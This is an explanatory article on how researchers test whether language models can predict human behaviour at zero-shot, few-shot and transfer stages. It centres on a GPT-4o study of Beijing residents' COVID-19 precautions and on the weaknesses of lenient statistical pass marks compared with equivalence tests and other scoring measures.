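# Zero-shot, few-shot and transfer tests of whether language models can predict human behaviour in new contexts

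## How language models are used to predict people, and why they are tested in stages

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. It learns to do this from very large amounts of human writing. Much of that writing concerns what people think and do, so social scientists have begun to use language models to predict how people will answer a survey, play an economic game or respond to a policy. The researcher describes a person and a situation, asks a question, and takes the model's continuation as a prediction of what that person would do. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this practice, also called "silicon sampling", as generating data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects.

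The use of language models to predict people has spread quickly. Recht's notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), mention several start-ups and hundreds of research papers, though Recht is "still confused why anyone thinks this is a good idea". In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) discusses simulated focus groups, in which a political campaign could question hundreds or thousands of synthetic voters. The evidence that such methods work is mixed. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated participants the treatments from earlier foreign-policy experiments on people. They recovered the direction of the human effects, though the match varied from task to task, and they recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to try on human groups. Pollsters at the Pew Research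 Center were less impressed. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

These findings are compatible, because a model may predict some things about people well and others badly. A staged test is one way to find out which predictions to trust. The model first predicts behaviour with no examples of it, then with some examples, and then after conditions have changed.

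### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

A researcher might want a language model to predict what share of a city's residents wear a mask in a lift. The researcher writes a *prompt*, the text the model receives. It describes a person (for example, a 34-year-old office worker), her situation (few infections in the city, a poster in the lobby recommending masks) and the possible answers (mask or no mask). The model completes the text with one of the answers.

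A single completion represents one imaginary resident on one occasion, so it is little use for estimating what share of residents would wear a mask. But the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "mask" on one run and "no mask" on the next. The researcher can run the prompt a hundred times and count how often each answer appears.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, describe a shortcut. The model computes a probability for every possible continuation anyway, so the researcher can read off the probabilities of the permitted answers and skip the sampling. If *s* is the prompt and *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ are the permitted answers, the predicted probability of answer *i* is

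*p*ᵢ = P(*c*ᵢ | *s*) / *Z*, where *Z* = P(*c*₁ | *s*) + … + P(*c*ₖ | *s*).

*Z* is the "validity rate", the total probability the model gives to permitted answers. If the model puts 0.45 on "mask", 0.30 on "no mask" and 0.25 on other text, then *Z* is 0.75 and the predicted chance of a mask is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Aher and colleagues adjust the wording of a prompt until *Z* is close to 1 and only then run the experiment, so that they can't tune the prompt towards the finding they hope for.

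That gives a prediction for one description. To predict the city, the researcher writes many descriptions whose ages, jobs and other traits match the city's population, and averages the predictions. Descriptions range from very brief to very detailed. Aher and colleagues vary only a title and a surname, so one of their simulated participants is described only as "Ms. Olson". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the "digital twin", for which the prompt contains one real person's survey answers and interview transcripts, and the prediction is about that person.

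A model can predict the average answer correctly and still get the spread of answers wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Anthis and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the output, and that an explicit label such as an age and an ethnicity may push the model towards a stereotype of the group.

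### The three stages

A model's *weights* are the numbers that are set during training and determine how it turns a prompt into probabilities. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights, in this field using records of human behaviour. A researcher can also put records in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each observed human response included there as an example is a *demonstration*. *Reference data* are the human responses that the model receives through fine-tuning or in the prompt. *Test data* are human responses that the researcher withholds from the model and uses only to score its predictions. A *context* is the set of circumstances in which people acted: who they were, when they acted, how the question was worded, which rules and incentives applied, and what actions were open to them.

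Now suppose the city surveyed 900 residents in December, when there were few infections and masks in lifts were voluntary. It surveyed 900 different residents the following August, after an outbreak had led it to make masks compulsory.

In the *zero-shot* stage, the model predicts the December answers from a description of the residents and of the situation in December. The prompt may contain other facts about the residents, even how worried they say they are about infection, but no example of anyone wearing or not wearing a mask. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a test of this sort, in which the prompts contained a description of a person, the text to judge and the experimental condition. In aggregate, the models' ratings reproduced several patterns found in human ratings.

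In the *few-shot* stage, the model's weights stay the same, but the prompt also contains observed answers from the same context as the test cases. The researcher might pick 300 of the December residents at random, put their descriptions and answers into the prompt, and have the model predict the other 600 residents' answers.

The *transfer* stage takes the reference data from one context and the test data from another. The model gets the December answers, either as demonstrations or through fine-tuning, along with a description of the August outbreak and the new rule. It has to predict what residents did in August without using any August answers.

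| Stage | What the model receives | What the researcher withholds | What a pass should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A description of the December residents and their situation | All 900 December answers | Prior knowledge of how such people behave |
| Few-shot | The same, plus 300 December answers | The other 600 December answers | Ability to learn from examples |
| Transfer | December answers, plus a description of the August residents and their situation | All 900 August answers | Ability to carry what it learned to changed conditions |

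A pass means that the predictions come close enough to the test data by some agreed rule.

Testing in this order helps show why a model fails. If a model can't predict the answers of 600 residents in December, even when given the answers of 300 others, then a bad prediction for August can't be blamed on the new rule, because the model was already failing before the rule arrived. For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) required a pass at the few-shot stage before going on to transfer in *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, where they ran all three stages on eleven precautions, such as wearing masks in lifts, among Beijing residents during COVID-19.

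### When there is no correct answer

The names of the first two stages come from research on language tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Researchers at the time usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and varied the prompt instead. A few-shot prompt contained as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt contained a single demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt contained an instruction in plain language and no demonstrations. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

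Unlike an answer to a trivia question, a prediction about whether a resident wears a mask in the lift can be checked only against what she did. Two residents with the same age, job and neighbourhood may do opposite things, so the natural target is usually a distribution, such as 70% masks and 30% none. The researcher scores the model on how close its own distribution comes to that target.

A model can predict people badly because it gives the correct answer. Aher and colleagues gave simulated participants a general-knowledge quiz with questions such as the melting point of aluminium. With some newer models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated participants gave the exact figure, 660 degrees centigrade. That answer would earn full marks on a benchmark of facts, but it is a very poor prediction of what ordinary people would say.

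The correct answer and the answer a person would give can differ even on a question of grammar. "The old man the boat" is grammatical ("man" is the verb), though it looks wrong on a first reading. If a prompt has the model classify the sentence, it tests grammar, and the correct answer is "grammatical". Having the model complete a report of Ms. Olson's verdict instead tests whether it can predict readers, and the better answer may well be that she called the sentence ungrammatical.

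Demonstrations also play a different role when the task is predicting people. An English sentence paired with its French translation mainly shows the model what the task is, and the model still has to translate the next sentence. A record of whether someone wore a mask also shows the task, but it is direct evidence of how common mask-wearing is. If 270 of the 300 December residents in the prompt wore masks, 90% is a sensible guess for the other 600, and a model could reach it by counting, without knowing anything about people.

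The "zero" in "zero-shot" is also ambiguous. Brown and colleagues use it to mean that the prompt contains no demonstrations. They say their terms leave open whether a model learns a task when prompted or recognises patterns from its training. For a zero-shot simulation of an experiment, Aher and colleagues also require that the training data contain no earlier data specific to that experiment, since the model may otherwise repeat them. They concede that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on an enormous body of text.

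The two conditions need separate names because they need separate checks. Reading a prompt is enough to confirm that it contains no demonstrations, but not that the December survey, or a newspaper article about it, was absent from the training text. A test can therefore use a zero-shot prompt and still be affected by *training leakage*, the presence of the test study, its results or close copies in the model's training text.

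### Predictions about situations nobody has faced

If the city already has 900 answers from December, it would mainly want a model to predict what residents would do under a rule it hasn't yet introduced. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, argue that the settings of greatest interest are often untested, so a simulation's usefulness depends on whether it still matches people after the rules, incentives or available actions change. One of their examples is a payment scheme whose operator has experimental data under the current rates and wants to revise those rates. Another is a market designer, such as an auction house, that has records of bidding under one format and plans to use a different one. Anthis and colleagues hope simulations will allow trial runs of large-scale policy changes.

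Older statistical methods work poorly here because they need data from similar situations. Chen and colleagues cite a conventional model of COVID-19 precautions that needed over 2,600 survey responses to fit acceptably. Nobody has those responses at the start of a new epidemic. A language model can make a prediction from a written description of the new disease and rules, but researchers still need grounds for believing it.

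Researchers usually justify using a language model to predict people by comparing its answers with human answers where they have both. If the match is good, they use the model alone in related situations where they have no human answers. Hullman and colleagues call this pattern *validate-then-simulate*, following Kozlowski and Evans's *Simulating Subjects* (2025).

Much depends on what "related" means, and Hullman and colleagues doubt that a good match in one place can guarantee unbiased results in another. Zero-shot and few-shot tests on the December survey don't show whether the model can predict behaviour in any other month or under any other rule. The transfer stage tests one such step, with August standing in for the future. The city can check the prediction because it also ran a survey in August.

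How hard it is to predict behaviour in a new context depends on what has changed. Na and colleagues distinguish a new sample of people under the same rules, which tests whether a pattern recurs among different participants, from a change in the rules, which tests whether the pattern still holds. The 600 residents withheld in December are only a new sample. In August, the people are new, the epidemic is worse and masks are legally required, so a model that predicts voluntary mask wearing in December very well could still be badly wrong about how many residents obey the requirement.

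## A complete three-stage protocol: preventive behaviour in Beijing during COVID-19

Chen and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Microsoft Research, ran all three stages on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, using two surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. The results look good, but how good they are depends on details that aren't clear from the stage names, such as what the zero-shot prompts contained and how many precautions were still in the test by the end.

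### The surveys

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had collected the human answers for *Balancing act*, a study of how community rules affect people's precautions. *Dynamic evolution of public risk perception and preventive behaviors* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes what appear to be the same surveys in more detail. In December 2020, 980 residents of six communities in Beijing's Haidian district gave valid answers to an online questionnaire. In August 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading, 120 residents of three Haidian communities under movement restrictions did the same. Different people answered the two surveys, so Chen and colleagues paired each of the 120 August respondents with a similar respondent from December.

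Residents rated how often they took each precaution, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and how worried they were about various routes of infection, from 1 to 6. Chen and colleagues used eleven of the precautions. Two were wearing a mask in lifts and in the community's green spaces. Four were disinfecting the home, items carried in from outside, the packaging of online purchases, and the water seals in drains (the water standing in the bend of a drain, which keeps sewer air out). The other five were keeping those seals intact, washing hands after coming home, closing the toilet lid before flushing, using separate serving utensils, and avoiding frozen food. The precaution ratings are self-reports, so a model that passes has matched what residents said they did.

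The study distinguishes three levels of community control, from least to most strict: regular control (the everyday regime), self-health monitoring, and isolation at home. The December answers cover only regular control. For August, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the questionnaire from 32 questions to 72, adding questions about residents' worries and precautions at each level. The August answers for all three levels therefore come from a single questionnaire, not from separate surveys taken as the rules changed.

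### Predicting behaviour now and later

The researchers split the prediction task between two modules, which prompt the same model in different ways. The *static module* predicts what a resident does under current conditions. Its prompt describes the resident's age, gender, education and occupation. It then gives the state of the epidemic (how contagious and deadly the virus is, and the numbers of cases and deaths), the control measures in the community, and the resident's level of worry as measured in the survey. To make the descriptions more concrete, the researchers gave each resident an invented Chinese name and turned age ranges into exact ages, so someone in the 20–30 bracket might become a 24-year-old.

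For each precaution, GPT-4o produces a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a reason for it. The researchers run the prompt ten times, average the likelihoods and convert the average to the survey's five-point scale by dividing the range into five equal bands. An average of 0.72, for example, falls in the fourth band and becomes a 4.

Averaging removes most of the model's random variation and gives each simulated resident one score per precaution. The spread in the predicted answers therefore has to come mostly from differences between the descriptions. Two simulated residents with the same description will get nearly the same score, even if the real residents behaved quite differently.

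The *dynamic module* predicts what a resident will do after conditions change. GPT-4o is given the resident's details and level of worry in December, along with a description of how the epidemic and the rules changed by August, and estimates the new level of worry. The researchers again average ten runs and round the result to the six-point worry scale. They then put this predicted worry into the static module, which predicts the August precautions, so an error in the predicted worry can carry over into the predicted precautions.

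The matching matters because the dynamic module is meant to follow one person through time, but the data don't track anyone from December to August. The module instead starts from a December resident and predicts the behaviour of a similar resident in August.

### Scores and gates

To score a precaution, Chen and colleagues compare the distribution of simulated answers with the distribution of real ones. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If *F*(*k*) is the share of residents who score *k* or lower, the test statistic is

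*D* = the largest value of |*F*ₛᵢₘ(*k*) − *F*ₒᵦₛ(*k*)| over all *k*.

Suppose 20% of simulated residents and 30% of real ones score 3 or lower on washing their hands. The gap at 3 is 0.10, and *D* is 0.10 if no other point on the scale has a bigger gap. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a *D* at least this large if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. A precaution passes when its p-value is above 0.001. This rule is lenient because only very strong evidence of a mismatch counts as a failure.

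Each precaution advances through the protocol separately. It must pass the few-shot stage before it goes on to transfer, and it must pass in the static module before it moves to the dynamic module. A precaution that fails the zero-shot stage can still go on.

| Module and stage | Reference data | Test data | Precautions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, zero-shot | None | December answers | 8 of 11 |
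| Static, few-shot | One third of the December answers | The other two thirds | 9 of 11 |
| Static, transfer | December answers | August answers at all three control levels | 7 of 11 (9 had passed the few-shot gate) |
| Dynamic, zero-shot | None | August answers, predicted from December, at all three levels | 6 of 6 under isolation, 67% under monitoring, 44% under regular control |
| Dynamic, few-shot | One third of the December-to-August records under regular control | The other two thirds | 7 of 7 |
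| Dynamic, transfer | December-to-August records under regular control | August answers, predicted from December, under monitoring and isolation | 6 of 7 at each level |

In the original design, Chen and colleagues list the December reference data for static transfer as covering all three control levels, but elsewhere they describe December as a period of regular control. If the second description is correct, the model had no examples of behaviour under monitoring or isolation when it predicted the August answers, which makes the transfer harder.

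### Results in the static module

With no examples, GPT-4o passed the test for eight of the eleven precautions. It failed for washing hands after coming home, keeping drain seals intact and disinfecting the packaging of online purchases. It did best on mask wearing in green spaces, with a *D* of 0.075 and a p-value of 0.890.

Chen and colleagues don't give the sample size for each test in the main text, but those two numbers are enough to infer it for this one. A gap of 0.075 gives a p-value of about 0.89 with 120 simulated and 120 real residents, but would give about 0.008 with 980 of each. The December test therefore almost certainly used the 120 matched residents, not the full survey. If the few-shot stage also used them, its prompts drew on the answers of 40 people, and the test covered the other 80.

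The few-shot stage raised the number of precautions whose predictions passed from eight to nine. Keeping drain seals intact and disinfecting packaging now passed, but regularly disinfecting the home, which had passed with no examples, failed once the prompt included examples from the same survey. Hand washing, one of the most ordinary precautions on the list, failed both with and without examples.

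In the transfer stage, seven precautions passed at all three control levels in August. The two kinds of mask wearing were the only precautions that passed the few-shot gate and then failed, even though the model had matched mask wearing in green spaces very closely in December. Here, a very close match in one context did not predict whether the model would pass in the next.

Chen and colleagues think GPT-4o failed to predict mask wearing because masking depends heavily on local surroundings and on how each community applies its rules. They also note that only one community went through all three levels of control, so the August data are weak evidence of how communities differ. The survey averages suggest another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that precautions against airborne infection, which include masks, averaged 4.15 under regular control, rose to 4.32 under monitoring and fell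 to 4.05 under isolation, when residents were mostly indoors. A model that predicted more mask wearing each time the rules tightened would get the last step wrong. The failed test doesn't show the direction of the error, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o made this mistake.

The seven precautions that passed are mostly household routines, such as closing the toilet lid and disinfecting drain seals. August behaviour may be easier to predict from December's for routines like these. Average drain disinfection, for instance, rose only from 3.31 to 3.48 between the surveys. The main text reports no baseline, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o did better than a prediction that nobody would change.

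The original abstract, which Chen and colleagues posted in January 2026, reported these counts as "predictive accuracy": 72.7% zero-shot, 81.8% few-shot and 77.8% in transfer. These are the shares of precautions that passed (8 of 11, 9 of 11 and 7 of 9), not the shares of residents whose behaviour the model predicted correctly. The transfer figure leaves out the two precautions that failed at the few-shot stage. Out of the original eleven, it would be 63.6%, lower than the zero-shot result. The current abstract no longer gives the percentages and describes the performance as "robust" in all three settings.

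### Results in the dynamic module

The dynamic module's task was harder because it had to predict the August worries before the August precautions. With no examples, all six precautions passed under isolation, compared with 67% under monitoring and 44% under regular control. Both kinds of mask wearing were among the consistent failures.

The percentages are not all based on the same list of precautions. A pass rate of 44% is impossible with six precautions but matches four out of nine, and nine had passed the static few-shot stage. Part of the difference between isolation and regular control may therefore reflect which precautions the researchers tested rather than how well the model predicted behaviour under each regime.

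In the few-shot stage, the model received a third of the December-to-August records under regular control as examples, and all seven precautions passed on the rest. The list of precautions had probably changed again, because seven is also the number that had passed static transfer, and the mask precautions were not among those. If these are the same seven, part of the rise from 44% to 100% comes from leaving out precautions that had already failed.

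For dynamic transfer, the model received the records under regular control and predicted behaviour under monitoring and isolation. Six of the seven precautions passed at each level. Closing the toilet lid failed, although it had passed static transfer.

This is a smaller change of context than "transfer" might suggest. The examples and the test answers both include August behaviour, which residents reported for the different control levels on the same questionnaire. The examples probably include answers from some of the people whose behaviour the model then had to predict. Human behaviour also changed little between levels. Zhang and colleagues report that the 19 precautions in their survey averaged 3.93 under regular control, 4.09 under monitoring and 3.98 under isolation. These averages can hide larger changes in single precautions, but on these figures a model that copied the answers under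 regular control would often be close to correct.

Chen and colleagues also mention repeating the work with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, but they give no pass counts for it in the main text. The detailed results are for GPT-4o only.

### What the model had before the test

The zero-shot prompts contained no examples of precautions, but they did contain other survey answers, including each resident's measured level of worry. They also contained a score for how strictly each community enforced its rules, which the researchers calculated by averaging its residents' ratings.

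Li and colleagues found that residents who perceived more risk tended to take more precautions, with an average coefficient of 0.32 in their statistical models. A zero-shot pass therefore shows that GPT-4o can infer a plausible level of precaution from a resident's worries and circumstances, but not that it could have predicted the December answers from public information about the city and the virus. A government that wanted to use the static module in a new epidemic would first have to survey people about their worries, though it could skip the questions about what they do.

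Static transfer has the same limitation, because although the model had no August precautions to learn from, its prompts contained the worries residents reported in August, on the same questionnaire as the behaviour it had to predict. It therefore tests whether the model can infer behaviour from worry under new conditions, not whether it could have forecast August behaviour in December. The dynamic module comes closer to a forecast because it predicts the August worries itself, at least when its prompts contain no August examples.

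The epidemic was not new to GPT-4o either. The protocol treated August 2021, the date of the second survey, as a new context, but the model's pre-training data runs up to October 2023, more than two years later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The model could therefore have learned from a huge amount of writing about COVID-19, including news of the Delta variant, Chinese control measures and research on who wore masks.

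General knowledge of the pandemic is more likely to have helped GPT-4o than memorised survey results. The two articles that describe the results came out in July and August 2025, after the model's training data end, although the surveys are older and some findings could have appeared elsewhere. Much less general knowledge would be available for a disease that had just appeared.

Chen and colleagues also gave the model a collection of findings from research on epidemics and precautions, which improved its predictions only slightly. They attribute this to the collection's small size and the differences in method between the studies. The model's training text may also have already contained much of the same information.

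### Does the model capture the logic of behaviour?

Besides finding that the simulated answers resemble the real ones, Chen and colleagues describe their framework as "effectively capturing the internal logic of preventive behaviors". On their account, news of the epidemic and changes in the rules alter how much risk people perceive, which then alters what they do. Habit explains which precautions last. They also argue that community controls have a "dual effect" because strict rules alert residents to danger but can also make them feel protected.

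The transfer results give this some support. Residents' average score for avoiding frozen food fell from 3.61 in December to 3.20 in August, and the model's prediction still passed. A model that had learned something about why people avoid frozen food might well pass, but the pass mark is so lenient that a model whose prediction hardly changed might well pass too.

The main difficulty is that the researchers built the proposed logic into the framework. The dynamic module updates worry and then uses it to predict behaviour, and the prompt instructs the model to take worry into account. One would therefore expect simulated behaviour to depend on worry, whether or not real behaviour does.

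The scoring can't settle the matter because it compares whole distributions of precautions. If someone shuffled the predictions so that the most worried resident received the prediction made for the least worried, the distribution and the score would stay the same, even though the link between worry and behaviour had vanished.

The human data also include a result that the simple chain from worry to precaution doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues found that average worry rose from 4.92 under monitoring to 5.07 under isolation, while average precautions fell from 4.09 to 3.98. They attribute the fall to residents staying at home and meeting fewer people. Residents may also have taken fewer precautions because they felt protected by the rules, as the dual effect would predict, but a simpler explanation for wearing a mask less often in a lift is that they had fewer occasions to do so.

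Much of the evidence about habit comes from a further simulation, set after China abandoned most of its COVID-19 controls in December 2022. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to describe a far more contagious but less deadly virus, marked every community measure as cancelled, and had GPT-4o predict what residents would do. Most precautions declined in its predictions. The score for avoiding frozen food fell to 2.99, while the score for disinfecting drain seals rose slightly to 3.54. For drain disinfection, the ease of forming the habit appeared in 34% of the model's explanations, in phrases such as "low cost", and the possibility that the virus might spread through drains appeared in 40%.

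Those reasons are plausible, but the model generated them alongside its predictions, and no residents were asked for theirs. Chen and colleagues call the exercise a test of "forward-looking predictive capabilities", although the policy changed ten months before GPT-4o's training data end. They have no survey from December 2022 to compare with the predictions, and none for the 120 hypothetical combinations of virus and control measures from which they derive the dual effect.

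## Pass marks, baselines and human ceilings

In the Beijing test, a precaution counted as passing if the distribution of simulated answers was close enough to the distribution of real ones. That might be enough for a city deciding how many masks to stock, but a clinic that wants to know which patients will skip a precaution needs predictions about individuals. A close match between distributions is weak evidence that a model can make those predictions.

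### Four targets

Suppose four residents rate how often they wear a mask in the lift, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and two models predict their answers.

| | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C | Resident D | Average answer | Average miss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Model 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

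Model 1 matches the distribution of answers perfectly, with one resident at each of 1, 2, 4 and 5, but gets every resident's answer wrong. Model 2 gets the distribution badly wrong, but its predictions are, on average, half as far from each resident's answer as Model 1's. Both models get the average answer exactly right. Which model is better depends on whether the goal is to predict each person's answer, the distribution or the average.

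The fourth target is the effect of an intervention, meaning the difference between what people do with it and without it. If 60% of residents wear masks without a poster in the lobby and 70% with one, the effect is 10 percentage points. A model that predicts 40% and 50% misses both shares by 20 points but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 65% both times is closer on both shares, missing each by five points, but it predicts that the poster has no effect.

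Most researchers check only the easier targets. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviews 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of people. In 35 of them, the researchers compared only averages. In 11 they compared distributions, and in only six did they compare predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

To measure how well a model tells people apart, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions. This leaves each person's actual and predicted departures from the average. Across four public datasets, the squared correlation between the two ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%, where perfect predictions would score 100%. The models used some information about individuals, but very little. When the researchers randomly reassigned one dataset's predictions to other participants,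 the figure fell from 4.44% to almost nothing. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same pattern in other survey data, where models imitated groups far better than they imitated the individuals in them.

Improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another. Language models usually give answers that are too alike, and in one of the four datasets the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions was 63% of the human spread. Fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers raised it to 93%. But the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting who would give which answer, because it captured less of people's stable, question-specific leanings (1.71 percentage points of the variation between people, down from 4.31).

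### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Anyone testing a policy usually cares most about predicting its effect. That prediction is also the hardest to check, because it requires an experiment on people. Researchers therefore tend to check whether the simulated answers look realistic and hope that the predicted effects will be right too.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested that hope on a climate experiment whose results were already known. The experimenters had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. The interventions included a message about the scientific consensus and writing a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants could work to have up to eight trees planted, all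 converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were given a profile of each participant and the text of any intervention that person had seen. Their predictions of people's answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. Two ordinary regressions fitted to the human data were only slightly more accurate, with average errors of 23.0 and 23.7 points. The gap was larger for the effects of the interventions, where the language models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4.

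Some of that difference comes from better information, because the regressions were fitted to data from people who received each intervention, while the basic prompts included no one's answers. Li and Ji also tested a few-shot prompt that added the answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. The predicted answers became more realistic, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude's error in predicting the effects rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

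They had picked the few-shot prompt by trying several prompts on the control group and looking for realistic answers, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour, was less consistently realistic but reduced the error in the effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Realism was also a poor guide to which countries the models would do well in, with a rank correlation of only 0.10 between errors in the answers and errors in the effects.

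Li and Ji attribute the errors partly to the models inferring behaviour too readily from attitudes. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with tree planting, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulations. The Beijing study may have the same problem, since its prompts have the model infer precautions from worry. Such inferences can't fully explain the errors, though, because the prompt with the best effect estimates also produced the strongest correlation between belief and planting, at 0.75. All three models are also small and old, so the size of the errors may not carry over to newer ones. Newer models' effect estimates would still need to be tested directly, because a match within each condition leaves the difference between conditions unchecked.

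Even a test on effects can be too easy, because a model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will find most of the real ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

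### What a p-value above 0.001 lets through

Chen and colleagues counted a precaution in Beijing as a pass if its Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was above 0.001. A low p-value is good evidence that the simulated and real distributions differ, but a high one isn't evidence that they match, because there may have been too few people to detect a difference.

A strict significance threshold such as 0.001 makes this test easier for the model, which passes if the researcher finds no significant difference. In most research, the purpose of a strict threshold is to avoid reporting a difference that isn't there.

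How large a gap can pass? For *n* simulated and *m* real residents, the probability that chance alone produces a largest gap of at least *d* is, when that probability is small, approximately

2 × exp(−2*d*² × *nm* / (*n* + *m*)).

Setting this equal to the threshold *α* and solving for *d* gives the critical distance:

*d* = √(−0.5 × ln(*α*/2)) × √((*n* + *m*) / (*nm*)).

With *α* = 0.001, the first factor is about 1.95. The second depends only on the number of people and grows as the samples shrink.

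| Simulated and real residents (each) | Largest gap that passes | How far off the average can be on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | 0.09 | 0.35 points |
| 120 | 0.25 | 1.0 point |
| 80 | 0.31 | 1.2 points |
| 40 | 0.44 | 1.7 points |

The last column follows from a simple worst case. Suppose a model predicts that 30 of 120 residents never wear a mask when in fact they always do, and is right about everyone else. The cumulative distributions then differ by 0.25 at every step of the scale, and the predicted average is a full point too low. The p-value is about 0.0011, so the prediction passes.

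These sizes are illustrations, although the zero-shot test in Beijing probably used 120 residents and the few-shot test 80. If so, the pass mark was easier to meet in the few-shot test. A prediction with a gap of 0.28 would fail with 120 residents but pass with 80. This could explain some of the rise from eight passes to nine. Scoring both tests on the same 80 residents would remove the problem.

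The five-point scale makes the test even more lenient. The standard formula assumes continuous measurements, such as heights, which rarely tie. On a five-point scale nearly everyone ties with someone, and the two cumulative distributions can differ at only the first four answers, because both reach 100% at the fifth. A gap of 0.25 is therefore less likely to arise by chance than the formula implies, so its p-value is too high.

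A pass mark this wide is a poor test of whether a model has predicted a change. Beijing residents' avoidance of frozen food fell by 0.41 points. If that fall is spread evenly over the scale, the gap at each step is only about 0.10, so a model that copied the December answers would pass easily.

### Testing for closeness

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an *equivalence test* starts by assuming that the model's error is too large. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, which is the largest error that would be acceptable in practice. The model passes only if the data rule out an error of that size or larger.

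Suppose the city can tolerate an error of 10 percentage points in the predicted share of residents who wear masks. The model predicts 70%, and 56 of 80 surveyed residents (70%) wear them. The true share in the city could be somewhat higher or lower. A 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to the usual 5% error rate in an equivalence test, runs from about 62% to 78%. The whole interval lies within 10 points of the prediction, so the model passes.

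Small samples now make the test harder to pass, as they should. With 28 mask wearers among only 40 residents, the observed share is again 70%, but the interval runs from 58% to 82%. The model fails even though its prediction matches the survey exactly, because 40 people are too few to establish that the error is below 10 points.

The same method works for a whole distribution. The researcher estimates the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers, calculates how large the true distance could plausibly be, and passes the model if even that upper limit is within the margin. Choosing the margin is the difficult part. It should depend on the decision the forecast will inform, such as how wrong a forecast could be before the city ordered too few masks. The researcher has to state the margin before seeing the results, because almost any model can be made to pass if it is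 chosen afterwards.

### Measuring the size of a miss

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic does not account for how far apart the answers are. It is 0.25 whether a model moves a quarter of residents from "always" to "never" or only one step down, from "always" to "often".

The *Wasserstein distance* distinguishes these cases. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many answers move and how far. Moving a quarter of residents by four points gives a distance of 0.25 × 4 = 1, and moving them by one point gives 0.25. The result is in the units of the original scale, so it is easy to interpret. The answers must have an order and a distance between them, so the measure can't be used for a choice between brands.

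Both measures compare whole groups, so they would give Model 1 in the four-resident example a perfect score. *Negative log-likelihood* instead scores the prediction for each person. The model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, 0.5 scores 0.69 and 0.01 scores 4.6. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score sharply.

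If 70% of residents wear masks, a model that gives each resident a 70% chance of wearing one gets an average score of 0.61, slightly better than the 0.69 it would get by giving each a 50% chance. A model that distinguishes between residents and assigns a probability of 0.9 to what each one does scores 0.11. Shuffling its predictions among the residents would make this score much worse but leave the Wasserstein distance unchanged.

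A raw distance is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Na and colleagues, who simulate people in economic games, put theirs on a common scale:

*S* = 100 × (*D*(reference) − *D*) / (*D*(reference) − *D*(human)).

*D* is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human outcomes. *D*(reference) is the distance for an uninformed prediction, such as that players choose at random among the permitted actions. *D*(human) is the expected distance between two equally sized samples of people. It is above zero because two groups playing the same game will differ by chance.

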